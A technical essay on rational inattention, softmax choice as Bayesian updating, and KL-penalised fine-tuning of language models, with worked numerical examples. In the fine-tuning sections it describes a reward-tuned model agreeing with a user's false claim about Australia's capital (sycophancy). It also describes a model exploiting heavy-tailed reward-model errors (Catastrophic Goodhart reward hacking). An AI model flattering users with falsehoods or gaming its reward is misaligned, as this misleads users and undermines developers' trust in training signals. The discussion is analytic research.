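The value U(x, s) of option x depends on the state of the world s. The agent doesn't know the state but has a prior μ(s). It first decides what to learn by choosing which signals it might receive and how likely each signal is in each state. After receiving a signal, it updates by Bayes' rule and takes the option with the highest expected value. The model allows any such choice of signals, so the agent can study one question closely and ignore another.

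The price depends on the entropy of the agent's beliefs, H = −Σ p log p, which is 0.69 nats for an even split between two possibilities and zero for certainty. The agent pays

cost = (1/β) × [H(prior) − average H(posterior)]

The expression in brackets is the mutual information between the signal and the state. It is roughly proportional to the average number of yes-or-no questions the agent would have to ask to learn as much. The agent maximises expected value minus this cost.

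Suppose one of two options is worth 1 and the other 0, each is equally likely to be the better one, and the agent loses 0.5 for each nat of information it acquires, so β = 2. The best plan uses a signal that points to the better option with some probability q. After receiving the signal, the agent assigns probability q to its being right. A small increase in q raises the expected value by the same amount and raises the loss from acquiring information by 0.5 × log[q/(1 − q)] times that amount. These two changes are equal when the log odds are 2, which gives q ≈ 0.88.

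| What the agent learns | Chance of choosing correctly | Information (nats) | Cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The best plan | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Everything | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The agent picks the better option 88% of the time, as softmax predicts at β = 2. It never takes an option that looks worse to it, but it is only 88% sure of each choice and is wrong the other 12% of the time. An observer might mistake these errors for noise or carelessness.

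### The weighted softmax

The exponential form follows from what the agent would be foolish to pay for. An optimal plan never has two signals that lead to different beliefs but the same choice, because the agent could merge them, choose as before and pay for less information. Each option it takes therefore goes with a single posterior, and a plan amounts to a set of probabilities P(x | s) of taking option x in state s. Let Q(x) = Σₛ μ(s) P(x | s) be how often the agent takes x overall. The cost is then

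(1/β) Σₛ μ(s) KL(P(· | s) ‖ Q)

This is the KL penalty from the theory of free energy, with the agent's average behaviour as its default policy. That average is the best default, as in Genewein and Braun's account of an agent with several tasks, so we can treat the agent as choosing P and Q together. For any given Q, the problem splits into a separate free-energy problem for each state, and the solution is

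P(x | s) = Q(x) exp(βU(x, s)) / Σ_z Q(z) exp(βU(z, s))

Matějka and McKay prove that this holds for any prior. The best Q maximises the average free energy across states:

Σₛ μ(s) (1/β) log Σₓ Q(x) exp(βU(x, s))

The prior affects choices only through Q. In the two-option example, suppose the agent's prior probability that the first option is better is 0.7. The agent still ends up 88% sure of its choice, whichever option it takes, but it now takes the first 76% of the time. It chooses correctly 96% of the time when the first option is better and 70% of the time when the second is. An observer who left out Q and assumed β = 2 would conclude that the agent gets an extra 0.58 units of utility from the first option in either state. If the prior is above 0.88, the agent learns nothing and always takes the first option.

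The plain softmax, with equal weights, holds if the options are exchangeable in the prior, meaning that relabelling them would not change the agent's beliefs. For example, an employer may have a pile of applications that all look alike. When options are exchangeable, other features of the prior don't affect the choice probabilities in a given state, because the agent adjusts what it learns to suit the prior.

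β reflects the price of information here, so it doesn't measure a fixed level of skill or noise. With a prize of 2 in the symmetric example, the agent would buy more information and choose correctly 98% of the time.

### The train and the two buses

Debreu's objection that softmax moves travellers from the train to the buses when a second, identical bus is added does not apply to this agent. In Matějka and McKay's version, a traveller knows how long the train takes but not whether a bus is fast. Suppose the train is worth 0.5, a fast bus 1 and a slow bus 0, with fast and slow equally likely and β = 2. With one bus available, the traveller takes it 73% of the time when it is fast and 27% when it is slow, or half the time overall.

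Now add a bus of another colour that always runs at the same speed as the first. Under the plain softmax, the buses' share of trips would rise from 50% to 63%. In the weighted version, the two buses contribute

Q(red) exp(βU) + Q(blue) exp(βU) = [Q(red) + Q(blue)] exp(βU)

to every sum. Only their combined weight matters, and the best combined weight is still one half. The train keeps its share, and the traveller can divide the other trips between the buses in any way. Nobody has to set the weights by hand, but the traveller must know in advance that the buses run at the same speed.

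Buses that are similar but not identical are an intermediate case. If their speeds are independent, the traveller takes a bus 88% of the time at β = 2, compared with 75% if information were free. Matějka and McKay explain that the traveller saves on information by concentrating on which bus is better and learning less about how the buses compare with the train. If the correlation between the buses' speeds is below about −0.21, the traveller never takes the train, even though both buses may be slow in almost a fifth of cases.

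### How a new option can help an old one

Adding an option can also make an agent more likely to choose an existing one. Suppose a trader can set up one of two stalls at a market. An umbrella stall earns 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise, while a bread stall earns 0.5 in any weather. The chance of rain is 25%, and β = 2. Studying the weather isn't worth the effort, so the trader always sells bread.

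The trader can then also sell ice cream, which earns 2 if it is dry and loses 2 if it rains. These stakes are high enough to justify studying the weather closely, and once the trader has done that, it makes sense to sell umbrellas when rain looks likely. The trader now chooses the umbrella stall 25% of the time overall, up from zero, and 99% of the time on rainy days.

No random-utility model, in which the agent draws a value for each option and takes the highest, can produce this increase. If umbrellas have a higher value than both bread and ice cream on some draw, the agent would also have chosen them over bread alone, so adding an option cannot make an existing one more likely to be chosen.

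Rational inattention cannot explain every pattern of choice, because the result imposes two conditions on choice probabilities when the prior and the menu are fixed. First, the ratio between two options' probabilities must not change between states that differ only in a third option's value. Second, if two options lead to the same outcome, the ratio between their probabilities must be the same whatever that outcome is. Matějka and McKay prove that when the agent takes at least three options with positive probability, choices follow the weighted softmax if and only if they satisfy both conditions.

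Improving an option in the agent's prior also never makes the agent take that option less often. This can fail for a Bayesian agent that can't choose what to learn. Suppose option A is worth −2 or 4 with equal chances, and option B is worth 0 when A is bad and −2 when A is good. The agent receives a free signal that shows B's value to within 1, so it can always tell whether A is good, and it takes B the half of the time that A is bad. If B improves to 0 in both cases, the signal no longer reveals anything about A, and the agent always takes A because A is worth 1 on average. An agent that chooses what to learn would look for information about A instead.

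### Other prices for information

The softmax form depends on the entropy cost. Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2025), in *Modeling information acquisition via f-divergence and duality*, study a much larger family of costs and find that the optimal choice rule keeps a similar structure. Each option still has a weight that doesn't depend on the state, but another increasing function replaces the exponential. For example, if the cost in the symmetric two-option problem uses the Pearson chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence, the agent chooses correctly with probability 0.5 + β/8, which is 75% at β = 2 and 100% at β = 4.

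One model in the family describes an agent that learns first which group of similar states it is in and then which state within the group. Its behaviour is related to the nested logit model that McFadden used for similar options. Other models allow for inconclusive evidence, such as a medical test that sometimes gives no clear result. An agent with entropy costs would almost never choose such a test, because its information cost would include a signal it doesn't act on.

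*Discrete choice and rational inattention* (2020), by Mogens Fosgerau and colleagues, shows that for a given prior, a suitable information cost can reproduce the choice probabilities of any random-utility model with additive noise. An observer with data from only one prior therefore can't tell whether an agent's choices are random because its valuations are noisy or because it faces an information cost. The trader's stalls don't contradict this, because adding the ice cream stall changes the decision problem. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to change the menu or the prior.

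One argument for the entropy measure comes from *Rational Inattention* (2025), which considers an agent that values accurate predictions as well as utility and shows that the value of accuracy then takes the form of mutual information. However, information is a benefit in this agent's objective, so the argument supports measuring information this way more than it supports penalizing its use. Experiments would have to test whether people behave as if they faced such a penalty.

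### Laboratory tests of the entropy cost

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, showed students screens of 100 red and blue balls and asked them to choose between options whose payoffs depended on the number of red balls. The students knew in advance how likely each number was. They had no time limit, so anyone willing to count could find the right answer.

The first of four experiments tested whether adding a new option can make people choose an existing one more often. The screen showed either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal chances. Option A always paid 50 points, and each point added one percentage point to the chance of winning $20. Option B paid 52 or 55 points with 51 red balls and 30 or 40 points with 49. When the researchers added option C, which paid 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51, the 28 participants had a strong reason to find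 out the number. With 51 red balls, they chose B 55.6% of the time, up from 28.3% without C. With 49, B's share hardly changed. This is strong evidence against random-utility models and against the idea that people receive a fixed noisy signal.

The second experiment varied the reward for a correct answer between 5 and 95 points. The 52 participants became more accurate as the reward rose, which rules out a fixed capacity for information. But average accuracy rose only from 67% to 75%, much less than the entropy cost implies. Fitting β to the 67% accuracy at 5 points predicts accuracy above 99% at 40 points, but it was about 71%.

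Averaging over people with different information costs would make accuracy seem to respond too weakly to rewards, even if each person followed the theory. Dean and Neligh therefore also compared each person's accuracy at different rewards. In 66 of 221 comparisons, accuracy responded significantly less than predicted, and in 8 it responded significantly more.

A price per nat that rises as people acquire more information could explain this. Matějka and McKay note that their formula depends only on the price of the last unit, so the weighted softmax would still hold within each task. But β would differ between tasks, so a researcher couldn't use a β fitted at one reward to predict choices at another.

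The third experiment varied the prior probability that option A was correct from 0.5 to 0.85 and had mixed results. According to the theory, people should either reach the same posteriors as before or stop learning and always choose A. Of the participants who should have stopped learning, 33% to 46% did, depending on the prior, compared with 3% to 14% of those who should have continued. Among those who should have continued, the posteriors implied by their choices differed significantly from the earlier ones in only one of six comparisons.

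The last experiment, with 23 participants, is the hardest to reconcile with the entropy cost. One option paid $10 if there were 50 or fewer red balls, and the other paid $10 if there were more. People made more mistakes near the threshold, and accuracy rose by about three percentage points for each ball further away. Under the entropy cost, accuracy should be the same whatever the number of red balls, because entropy depends only on the probabilities of states, not on how alike they look. A rising price per nat can't explain the result, since accuracy would still be the same in all states with the same payoffs.

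Dean and Neligh (2023), the published version, confirm that people adjust their attention to incentives, but not in the way that a cost proportional to entropy predicts. In the models that fit best, telling similar states apart has a higher cost and accuracy responds less to rewards. Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 5*, compares the models on the second and fourth experiments together, using a score that penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. The entropy model scored 1,689 and the best alternative scored 421.

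The theory has had more success with choices between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones. *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice* found that choices became less random as the rewards grew and that a rational inattention model fitted better than standard models of discounting. However, the model assumes that randomness falls as rewards grow, so fitting it to the data could not have disproved this assumption.

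### Do people choose the right amount of attention?

Finding the best plan, like finding the best default policy, has the drawback that the agent must know the value of every option in every state. It must also know how much attention will cost.

People seem to misjudge their own attention costs. In *Is Attention Produced Optimally*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023) varied the reward for accuracy in several tasks and asked people how much they would pay to make the tasks easier. People offered more when accuracy mattered more, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had understood these costs correctly. Experience and feedback did not necessarily remove the error.

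Skill may affect how closely an agent follows the optimal plan. In *A Check for Rational Inattention*, Howard (2024) examined millions of online chess moves, where thinking longer improves the current move but leaves less time for later ones. Strong players balanced the two, as the theory predicts, while weaker players spent too long on their moves. Players also departed from the theory when they had less time. The optimal plan is therefore a better model of an agent with long practice at a task than of a beginner.

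### Learning by thinking

Matějka and McKay's agent is uncertain about the world but knows the best action for any belief it might hold. The agent in Ilut and Valchev's *Economic Agents as Imperfect Problem Solvers* instead sees its circumstances perfectly but doesn't know the best action, like someone who knows their exact income and savings but not how much to spend. Savage's bettor on a digit of π is in a similar position, since the bettor still has to calculate the digit but doesn't need to observe anything more.

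Deliberation gives this agent a noisy signal about the best action, and the effort required is proportional to the information in the signal. The agent starts with a first guess based on its past conclusions, giving more weight to those it reached in similar circumstances, and uses Bayes' rule to update that guess with the signal. The noise is in the agent's reasoning rather than in its choice of action, and the agent takes it into account when updating.

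The agent thinks only when its uncertainty is above a threshold. Suppose its estimate of the best action has a normal distribution, each unit of variance lowers its expected utility by 1, and β = 2. Reducing the variance from V to W takes ½ log(V/W) nats, so the agent should think until the variance falls to 0.25. It will deliberate in an unfamiliar situation where the variance is 1, but act on its first guess in a familiar one where the variance is 0.2.

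This can trap the agent in a bad habit. In Ilut and Valchev's main application, some people overestimate how much they should spend when they have little money, so they run down their savings and stay poor. Because their circumstances then hardly change, they are confident in their usual spending and don't reconsider it. The agent updates correctly on everything it has worked out, but it may never do the thinking that would reveal its mistake.

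In *Learning Optimal Behavior Through Reasoning and Experiences*, Ilut and Valchev (2024) let the agent learn both by thinking and from the results of its actions. They require it to choose more randomly when it is less sure what its actions are worth, so that it experiments. This leads to a softmax rule in which β depends on the agent's remaining uncertainty and tends to rise as it learns, even if the price of information stays the same.

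## When a softmax is a Bayesian posterior

Bayes' rule and softmax have similar formulas, and they are the same calculation when their weights agree. Some researchers therefore describe both choice and the training of language models as kinds of inference.

### The identity

Suppose both rules start from the same distribution Q over the same items x, which may be hypotheses or options. Given evidence d, Bayes' rule multiplies Q(x) by P(d | x), while softmax multiplies it by exp(βU(x)). Rescaling removes any factor that all the items share, so the two results are equal exactly when

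βU(x) = log P(d | x) + c

for every x with Q(x) > 0, where c is the same for all x.

We can write any posterior as a softmax by setting U(x) = (1/β) log P(d | x). A hypothesis that the evidence rules out gets a utility of minus infinity. For the learner who saw 7 successes in 10 trials, one natural choice is to let U be the average log-likelihood per trial, 0.7 log θ + 0.3 log(1 − θ), and β the number of trials, 10. After 70 successes in 100 trials, U would be the same and β would be 100. Gottwald and Braun similarly treat Bayesian inference as decision-making in which the limited resource is the number of data points. A low β then means that the agent has little data, and doesn't imply that the agent is noisy or careless.

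Going from a softmax to a posterior is harder, because it requires an event whose probability given x is proportional to exp(βU(x)). Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the utilities must have an upper bound Umax. If they do, we can invent an event called "success" with

P(success | x) = exp(β(U(x) − Umax))

In the earlier example with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 and β = 2, the options succeed with probabilities 1, 0.37 and 0.14, and conditioning on success gives the softmax probabilities.

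### What the success event means

Ortega and colleagues' rejection sampler accepts each option with exactly its probability of success. If an agent works this way, success is a real event in which the agent accepts the option it drew. An observer who knows only that the agent accepted its latest draw can use Bayes' rule to infer which option it was, but the agent has learned nothing new about the world.

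For most other agents, success is a mathematical device. As with the sampler's target, replacing Umax with a higher number makes success less likely but leaves the posterior the same, so we can't infer from choice data how probable success was. By contrast, we can check an ordinary likelihood, such as that of a slot machine paying out on 80% of plays.

Sometimes utility is naturally linked to an event, such as a plan working. Suppose an agent has two plans, which work 90% and 30% of the time, and its utility is the logarithm of that chance. At β = 1 and with an even default, softmax picks the better plan 75% of the time. This equals the posterior probability that a plan is the better one, given that it was chosen at random with equal probability and worked. But softmax is a poor way to choose between the plans, because the agent succeeds only 75% of the time, compared with 90% if it always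 picks the better plan. Raising β to 2 is equivalent to conditioning on two independent successes, and the agent then picks the better plan 90% of the time.

Reward can be evidence in the ordinary sense when its probability depends on an unknown fact, such as a slot machine's payout rate. The agent in a bandit task uses rewards this way when it updates its estimates. It then applies the softmax without observing anything further. If it treated its imagined success as an observation, it would also become too optimistic about luck, a problem that matters more in planning over many steps.

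Conditioning on an average gives exponential weights without an invented event. In *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, Gottwald and Braun (2020) consider many dice throws that average 2. Almost all sequences with this average have nearly the same share of each number: about 48% ones, 25% twos, 14% threes and so on down to 2% sixes. This is a softmax with a uniform default, a utility of minus the number of dots and β = 0.63. The evidence is the average, a real measurement that determines β. They add that Bayesian inference itself can take this form, as a search for the distribution that fits the available information and is closest to the prior in KL divergence.

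### Weighting two forecasters

Suppose one forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.4. A learner who initially trusts them equally then sees that it rains. Bayes' rule gives the first forecaster a weight of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or about 0.67. A learner with a β other than 1 raises each probability to the power β before rescaling, which at β = 2 is equivalent to counting the rainy day twice.

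| β | First forecaster's weight after rain | Weight after a dry day | Average weight the learner expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.498 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.520 |

The last column uses the learner's own probability of rain, 0.6, which is the average of the two forecasts. The weight starts at 0.5, so only β = 1 satisfies the martingale property, that a learner shouldn't expect its beliefs to move in a known direction. Before seeing any evidence, a learner with β = 2 already expects to become more confident in the first forecaster.

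Computer scientists use the same kind of rule, called exponential weights, to combine advice from experts. The learner weights each expert in proportion to exp(−β × total loss), where the total loss adds up how badly the expert did in each round. This is softmax with the negative of the total loss as the utility. If the loss in each round is minus the log of the probability the expert gave to what happened, β = 1 gives Bayes' rule with equal priors.

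In that case, the learner's total loss can exceed the best expert's by at most log N, where N is the number of experts. This is because the learner's combined forecast gives the whole sequence of outcomes at least 1/N of the probability that the best expert gave it. With two experts, the learner's total loss is at most 0.69 nats more than the better one's, however long they forecast and even if both forecast badly.

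Exponential weights also work with losses that have no connection to probability, such as the money lost by following an adviser. Suppose each loss is between 0 and 1 and the learner sees every expert's loss after each of T rounds. A learner that follows one expert per round, picked at random according to the weights, loses on average at most

(log N)/β + βT/8

more than the best expert. With 10 experts and 1,000 rounds, the best setting is β = 0.14, which keeps the difference below 34. A much higher β lets a short run of luck dominate the weights, while a much lower one makes the learner slow to drop bad experts.

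Some losses imply a likelihood. With squared error, exponential weighting matches Bayes' rule under the assumption that forecast errors are normally distributed with variance 1/(2β). For temperature forecasts in degrees, for example, choosing β = 1/18 amounts to assuming the errors have a standard deviation of 3 degrees.

### Bayesian updating with a learning rate

In 2016 the statisticians Pier Giovanni Bissiri, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker proposed using the same formula to update beliefs. In their generalised form of Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior times exp(−β × loss). Someone estimating a city's median commuting time can use the distance between each observed time and a proposed median as the loss, without having to model how commuting times are distributed.

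They require that updating on two batches of data in turn give the same result as updating on both at once. The exponential has this property because losses add, and the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. β, which they treat as a learning rate, still has to be chosen. Measuring commutes in hours instead of minutes divides the losses by 60, so β has to be 60 times as large to give the same posterior. With a log-likelihood as the loss, β = 1 is the natural setting if the model is right.

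A rate below 1 can help when the model is wrong. Suppose a learner reads about a rainy day in two newspapers and treats the reports as independent, although both papers copied the same news agency. The learner has mistakenly squared the likelihood, and a rate of β = 0.5 corrects this exactly.

It can also slow the swings of the agent that allows only for payout rates of 80% and 20% when the true rate is 50%. With β = 0.1, a typical lead of 10 payouts after 100 plays gives odds of 4 to 1 instead of a million to one, and the agent predicts a payout with probability 0.68 instead of 0.80. But a fixed β only delays the problem, because the typical lead grows with the square root of the number of plays. After 10,000 plays, the odds are back to a million to one. To prevent this, β must fall in proportion to one over the square root of the number of plays, as the best β for exponential weights does.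 If the true rate were 60%, the odds would still grow even with this falling β, because the lead would grow in proportion to the number of plays.

Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen found a more realistic failure in 2017, using simulated regression problems. About half of their data points had no noise, while the model assumed equal noise everywhere. Ordinary Bayesian updating favoured needlessly complicated curves and predicted badly. Lowering β largely solved the problem. They chose its value by checking how well hypotheses drawn from the posterior predicted the next data point. If the model is right, though, a lower β wastes data, and a learner with β = 0.5 needs twice as many observations to reach the same odds.

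### Fine-tuning a language model

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which gives them a base model Q. They then fine-tune it to produce replies with a high reward R(x). The reward may come from a second model that predicts which replies people prefer, or from a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Many developers also penalise the model for moving away from Q. For a given prompt, the fine-tuned model P should then maximise

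Σₓ P(x) R(x) − (1/β) KL(P ‖ Q)

This is the free energy of a decision, with whole replies as the options and the base model as the default policy. By the earlier derivation, it is highest at the softmax policy, so the target distribution is

P*(x) = Q(x) exp(βR(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that P* is a Bayesian update of the base model. Q is the prior, and exp(βR(x)) plays the part of the likelihood. They take rewards to be zero or negative and, for β = 1, define a success event with probability exp(R(x)). Fine-tuning then raises a lower bound on the log-probability of success:

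log P(success) ≥ Σₓ P(x) R(x) − KL(P ‖ Q)

The gap between the two sides is KL(P ‖ P*), so raising the bound brings the model closer to the posterior. This method is called variational inference, and it replaces a posterior that is hard to compute with the closest distribution in a more manageable family.

In one of their examples, success has a clear meaning. If the reward is the log-probability that a reply is inoffensive, P* at β = 1 is the base model conditioned on the reply being inoffensive. Suppose the base model gives three replies with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their chances of being inoffensive are 20%, 90% and 90%. The posterior probabilities are 0.18, 0.49 and 0.33. Setting β = 5 is like conditioning on five independent judges all finding the reply inoffensive. The first reply's probability falls almost to zero, and the other two have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40,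 the same three-to-two ratio as in the base model.

### What the Bayesian reading explains

The Bayesian reading gives a reason for the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the replies with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly and training explored every possible reply. A model that writes stories should be able to write more than one story, and the prior preserves the base model's variety and fluency.

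The Bayesian interpretation also separates the choice of a target from the method of reaching it. A fine-tuned model may write badly because the developer specified the wrong target or because training failed to reach the right one. There can also be several ways to reach the same target. For instance, a developer can sample from a posterior without changing the model by discarding unacceptable replies and generating new ones.

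Korbak and colleagues go further and question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework. They argue that maximising reward without a KL penalty leads to collapse, while some methods that match a target distribution work well even though they aren't equivalent to maximising reward. Whether the first claim holds depends on what the model is for. Many developers now leave out the penalty when they train models on problems with checkable answers, and the models still become more accurate on a single attempt, though their answers tend to become less varied.

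### Where the reading falls short

The posterior is a distribution over replies, not the model's beliefs about the world. Suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The base model corrects the user 70% of the time and agrees 30% of the time. If the reward for agreeing is higher by 1, the target at β = 2 agrees 76% of the time. The reward is evidence about what people like to read, not about which city is the capital.

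Rewards can also contain errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that a KL penalty doesn't protect against heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger. Suppose the base model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a reply that the reward model mistakenly scores at 10,000. Raising that chance to 1% increases the expected reward by about 100, but the KL divergence from the base model is only 0.08 nats. If errors have no upper limit, neither does the reward, and the success event no longer exists. Z may also be infinite, and then there is no target distribution.

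Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little help in choosing settings such as β. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) gives β a clearer meaning when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The log odds that the target answers correctly equal the base model's log odds plus β. For the target to be right 90% of the time, β must be 4.4 if the base model is right 10% of the time and 2.2 if it is right half the time. Dymetman therefore suggests specifying the desired share of correct answers and calculating β from it. In Bayesian terms, β is the strength of the evidence needed to move from the base model's success rate to the target's.

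Korbak and colleagues also mention that their account had yet to explain why, during fine-tuning, the expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. The target distributions follow this pattern if the base model's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The expected reward then rises by βσ² and the divergence is ½β²σ², so the gain is σ√(2KL). This doesn't explain why a model that hasn't yet reached its target should follow the same curve.

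### How close trained models come to the target

Training only approximates the target, because nobody can list every possible reply. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO, a common training algorithm, as one approximate method. A model can also score close to the maximum while remaining far from the target. The shortfall in score is KL(P ‖ P*)/β by the free-energy formula, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies to language models. At β = 1,000, a model that falls short by 0.01 is 10 nats from the target. A model would be just as far away if it produced only replies to which the target gave a total probability of 1 in 22,000.

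*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) directly estimated the distance between the posterior and models trained with PPO. KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, so each setting has two figures. They were 0.98 and 1.32 nats in one setting, 1.04 and 0.87 in another, and 19.37 and 14.07 in a third. A model that reproduced only 37% of its target, in the right proportions, would be 1 nat away, while at 14 nats it would reproduce less than a millionth. How well the posterior describes a trained model therefore varies greatly from task to task.

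More recent work focuses on problems with right and wrong answers. As β grows, the target approaches the base model conditioned on the answer being correct. This limit assigns no probability to wrong answers and keeps the base model's odds between correct ones, so it should preserve all the ways the base model can solve a problem.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, trained a model with seven billion parameters to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. They tested it on 200 new problems with up to 256 attempts at each. After training with GRPO, a popular variant of PPO, the model did much better than the base model on a single attempt, but the base model did better with 16 attempts per problem. On one problem they examined closely, the GRPO model wrote the same proof 16 times.

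These GRPO runs had no KL penalty, so they don't show how well penalised training reaches its target. With a strong penalty, equivalent to β = 10, the model kept most of the base model's ability to solve problems over many attempts, but it improved less on single attempts.

Kruszewski and colleagues blame the direction of the divergence. Standard training minimises KL(P ‖ P*), which heavily penalises replies the target rarely gives but barely penalises leaving out good ones. If the target splits evenly between two answers, a model that always gives one of them has a KL(P ‖ P*) of only 0.69 nats but an infinite KL(P* ‖ P). The team trained models with a family of divergences between these two. Models trained with divergences closer to KL(P* ‖ P) solved the most problems over 256 attempts, while those trained with divergences closer to KL(P ‖ P*) did best on single attempts.

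Dymetman reproduced the collapse in a case small enough to compute exactly. The model writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and is correct if the first and last are the same. It chooses the last symbol based only on the middle one, so it can't represent the ideal target. Training at β = 5 put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, and training at β = 10 put 97% on 000 alone. With very large β, the trained model's total variation distance from the base model conditioned on being correct was 0.67, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Another model in the same family could have reached a distance of about 0.37.

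However, the closer match isn't clearly better. The version of this model that minimised the divergence in the other direction was right only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the base model. Always writing 000 is sensible if only correctness matters. Dymetman also found that training could collapse when the model was able to represent the target, because the early push towards correct answers was so strong. Starting from a model trained at a moderate β reduced this problem.

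GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the target itself often lacks variety. At β = 1,000, which they call common, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward reply by about 10⁴³. If two correct replies have equal rewards, the target keeps the base model's odds between them, so a rare solution stays rare compared with a common one.

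They tested this by training a small language model to answer 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for either. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which was the more likely answer under the base model. This result is weaker support for their argument than it seems. Because the rewards were equal, the target distribution had the same odds between 1 and 2 as the base model. A complete collapse therefore means that training missed the target, unless the base model almost never answered 2. Any run that collapsed to 2 must have missed it, since 1 is more likely under the target.

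GX-Chen and colleagues restored variety by giving a higher reward to good replies that the base model rarely produced. The adjustment cancels the base model's preferences among good replies, and many runs then gave 1 and 2 about equally often. On the Bayesian reading, the adjusted reward is an odd kind of evidence, because its strength depends on the prior.

Researchers also disagree about whether changing the penalty is the right way to fix the collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts, and proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a penalty but changes what it measures. In a controlled test, several standard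 penalties, including both directions of KL divergence, either reduced accuracy or let the model drift further from the base model's distribution over correct answers than the new penalty did.

Developers can also approximate the target without training, by sampling more replies to each prompt. A method in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) generates a random number of replies and returns the one with the highest reward, which achieves nearly the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence as the exact target. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) uses a Markov chain that moves from reply to reply and gets closer to the target the longer it runs. Both methods avoid the difficulty of fitting a posterior into a model's parameters but require extra computation for every prompt.

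## Planning over many steps as inference

When an agent chooses a sequence of actions, each choice affects the options and rewards that come later. Suppose the agent knows the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the probability p(s′ | s, a) that this leads to state s′. It can plan by softmax, or it can imagine that its plan succeeded and use Bayes' rule to infer which actions it took. The two methods give the same result if the environment is deterministic, but otherwise the second makes the agent plan as if favorable outcomes were more likely than they are.

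### The soft Bellman recursion

A planner usually works backwards from the last step. Let V(s) be the total reward that a perfect planner can expect from state s onwards. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

A softmax agent can work backwards too. At every step it loses 1/β for each nat by which its policy P diverges from its default policy Q, so it maximises the expected total of

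r(s, a) − (1/β) log [P(a | s) / Q(a | s)]

The last decision is a one-step free-energy problem, and its maximum is (1/β) log Z. This is what it is worth to the agent to reach the state in which it makes that decision, so the agent can add it to the rewards of the step before. Repeating this for every step gives the soft Bellman recursion:

W(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ Q(a | s) exp(βW(s, a))

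P(a | s) = Q(a | s) exp(β[W(s, a) − V(s)])

The second line, called a log-sum-exp, replaces the maximum. It lies between the average of W under the default policy and the highest W, and it approaches the highest W as β grows.

Suppose a courier has to make two turns. After a left turn, one of the two possible second turns earns 1 and the other earns nothing. After a right turn, both possible second turns earn 0.8. A perfect planner goes left. With β = 1 and a uniform default, the left turn is worth 0.62 and the right turn 0.8, so the courier goes right 54% of the time. With β = 5, the left turn is worth 0.86 and the courier goes left 58% of the time. The values computed by the recursion reflect the agent's possible later mistakes, so a less precise agent favours plans in which those mistakes lose less reward.

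### Conditioning on success at every step

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews control as inference, which attaches an imagined success event to every step, with a probability proportional to exp(βr(s, a)). The agent then infers which actions it probably took, given that it started from its default policy and succeeded at every step.

Let M(s, a) be the probability of success at this step and all later ones, up to a constant factor that doesn't matter if all plans have the same number of steps. Working backwards,

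M(s, a) = exp(βr(s, a)) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) M(s′)

M(s) = Σₐ Q(a | s) M(s, a)

and Bayes' rule gives

P(a | s, success) = Q(a | s) M(s, a) / M(s)

In a deterministic environment, each action leads to a single state s′, so the sum in the first line reduces to M(s′). With V(s) = (1/β) log M(s) and W(s, a) = (1/β) log M(s, a), these equations become the soft Bellman recursion, and the softmax policy is exactly the Bayesian posterior.

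The courier's problem confirms this. At β = 1, the four routes have weights of e¹, e⁰, e^0.8 and e^0.8, or 2.72, 1, 2.23 and 2.23. The two routes that start with a right turn account for 54% of the total, as before. Levine's main argument for this approach is that it lets engineers apply the many existing methods of approximate inference to planning.

### How chance breaks the match

If an action can lead to several states, conditioning on success gives it the value

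W(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1/β) log Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) exp(βV(s′))

Where the soft Bellman recursion averages V(s′), the new formula averages its exponential, so a very good outcome can dominate the result even if it is unlikely.

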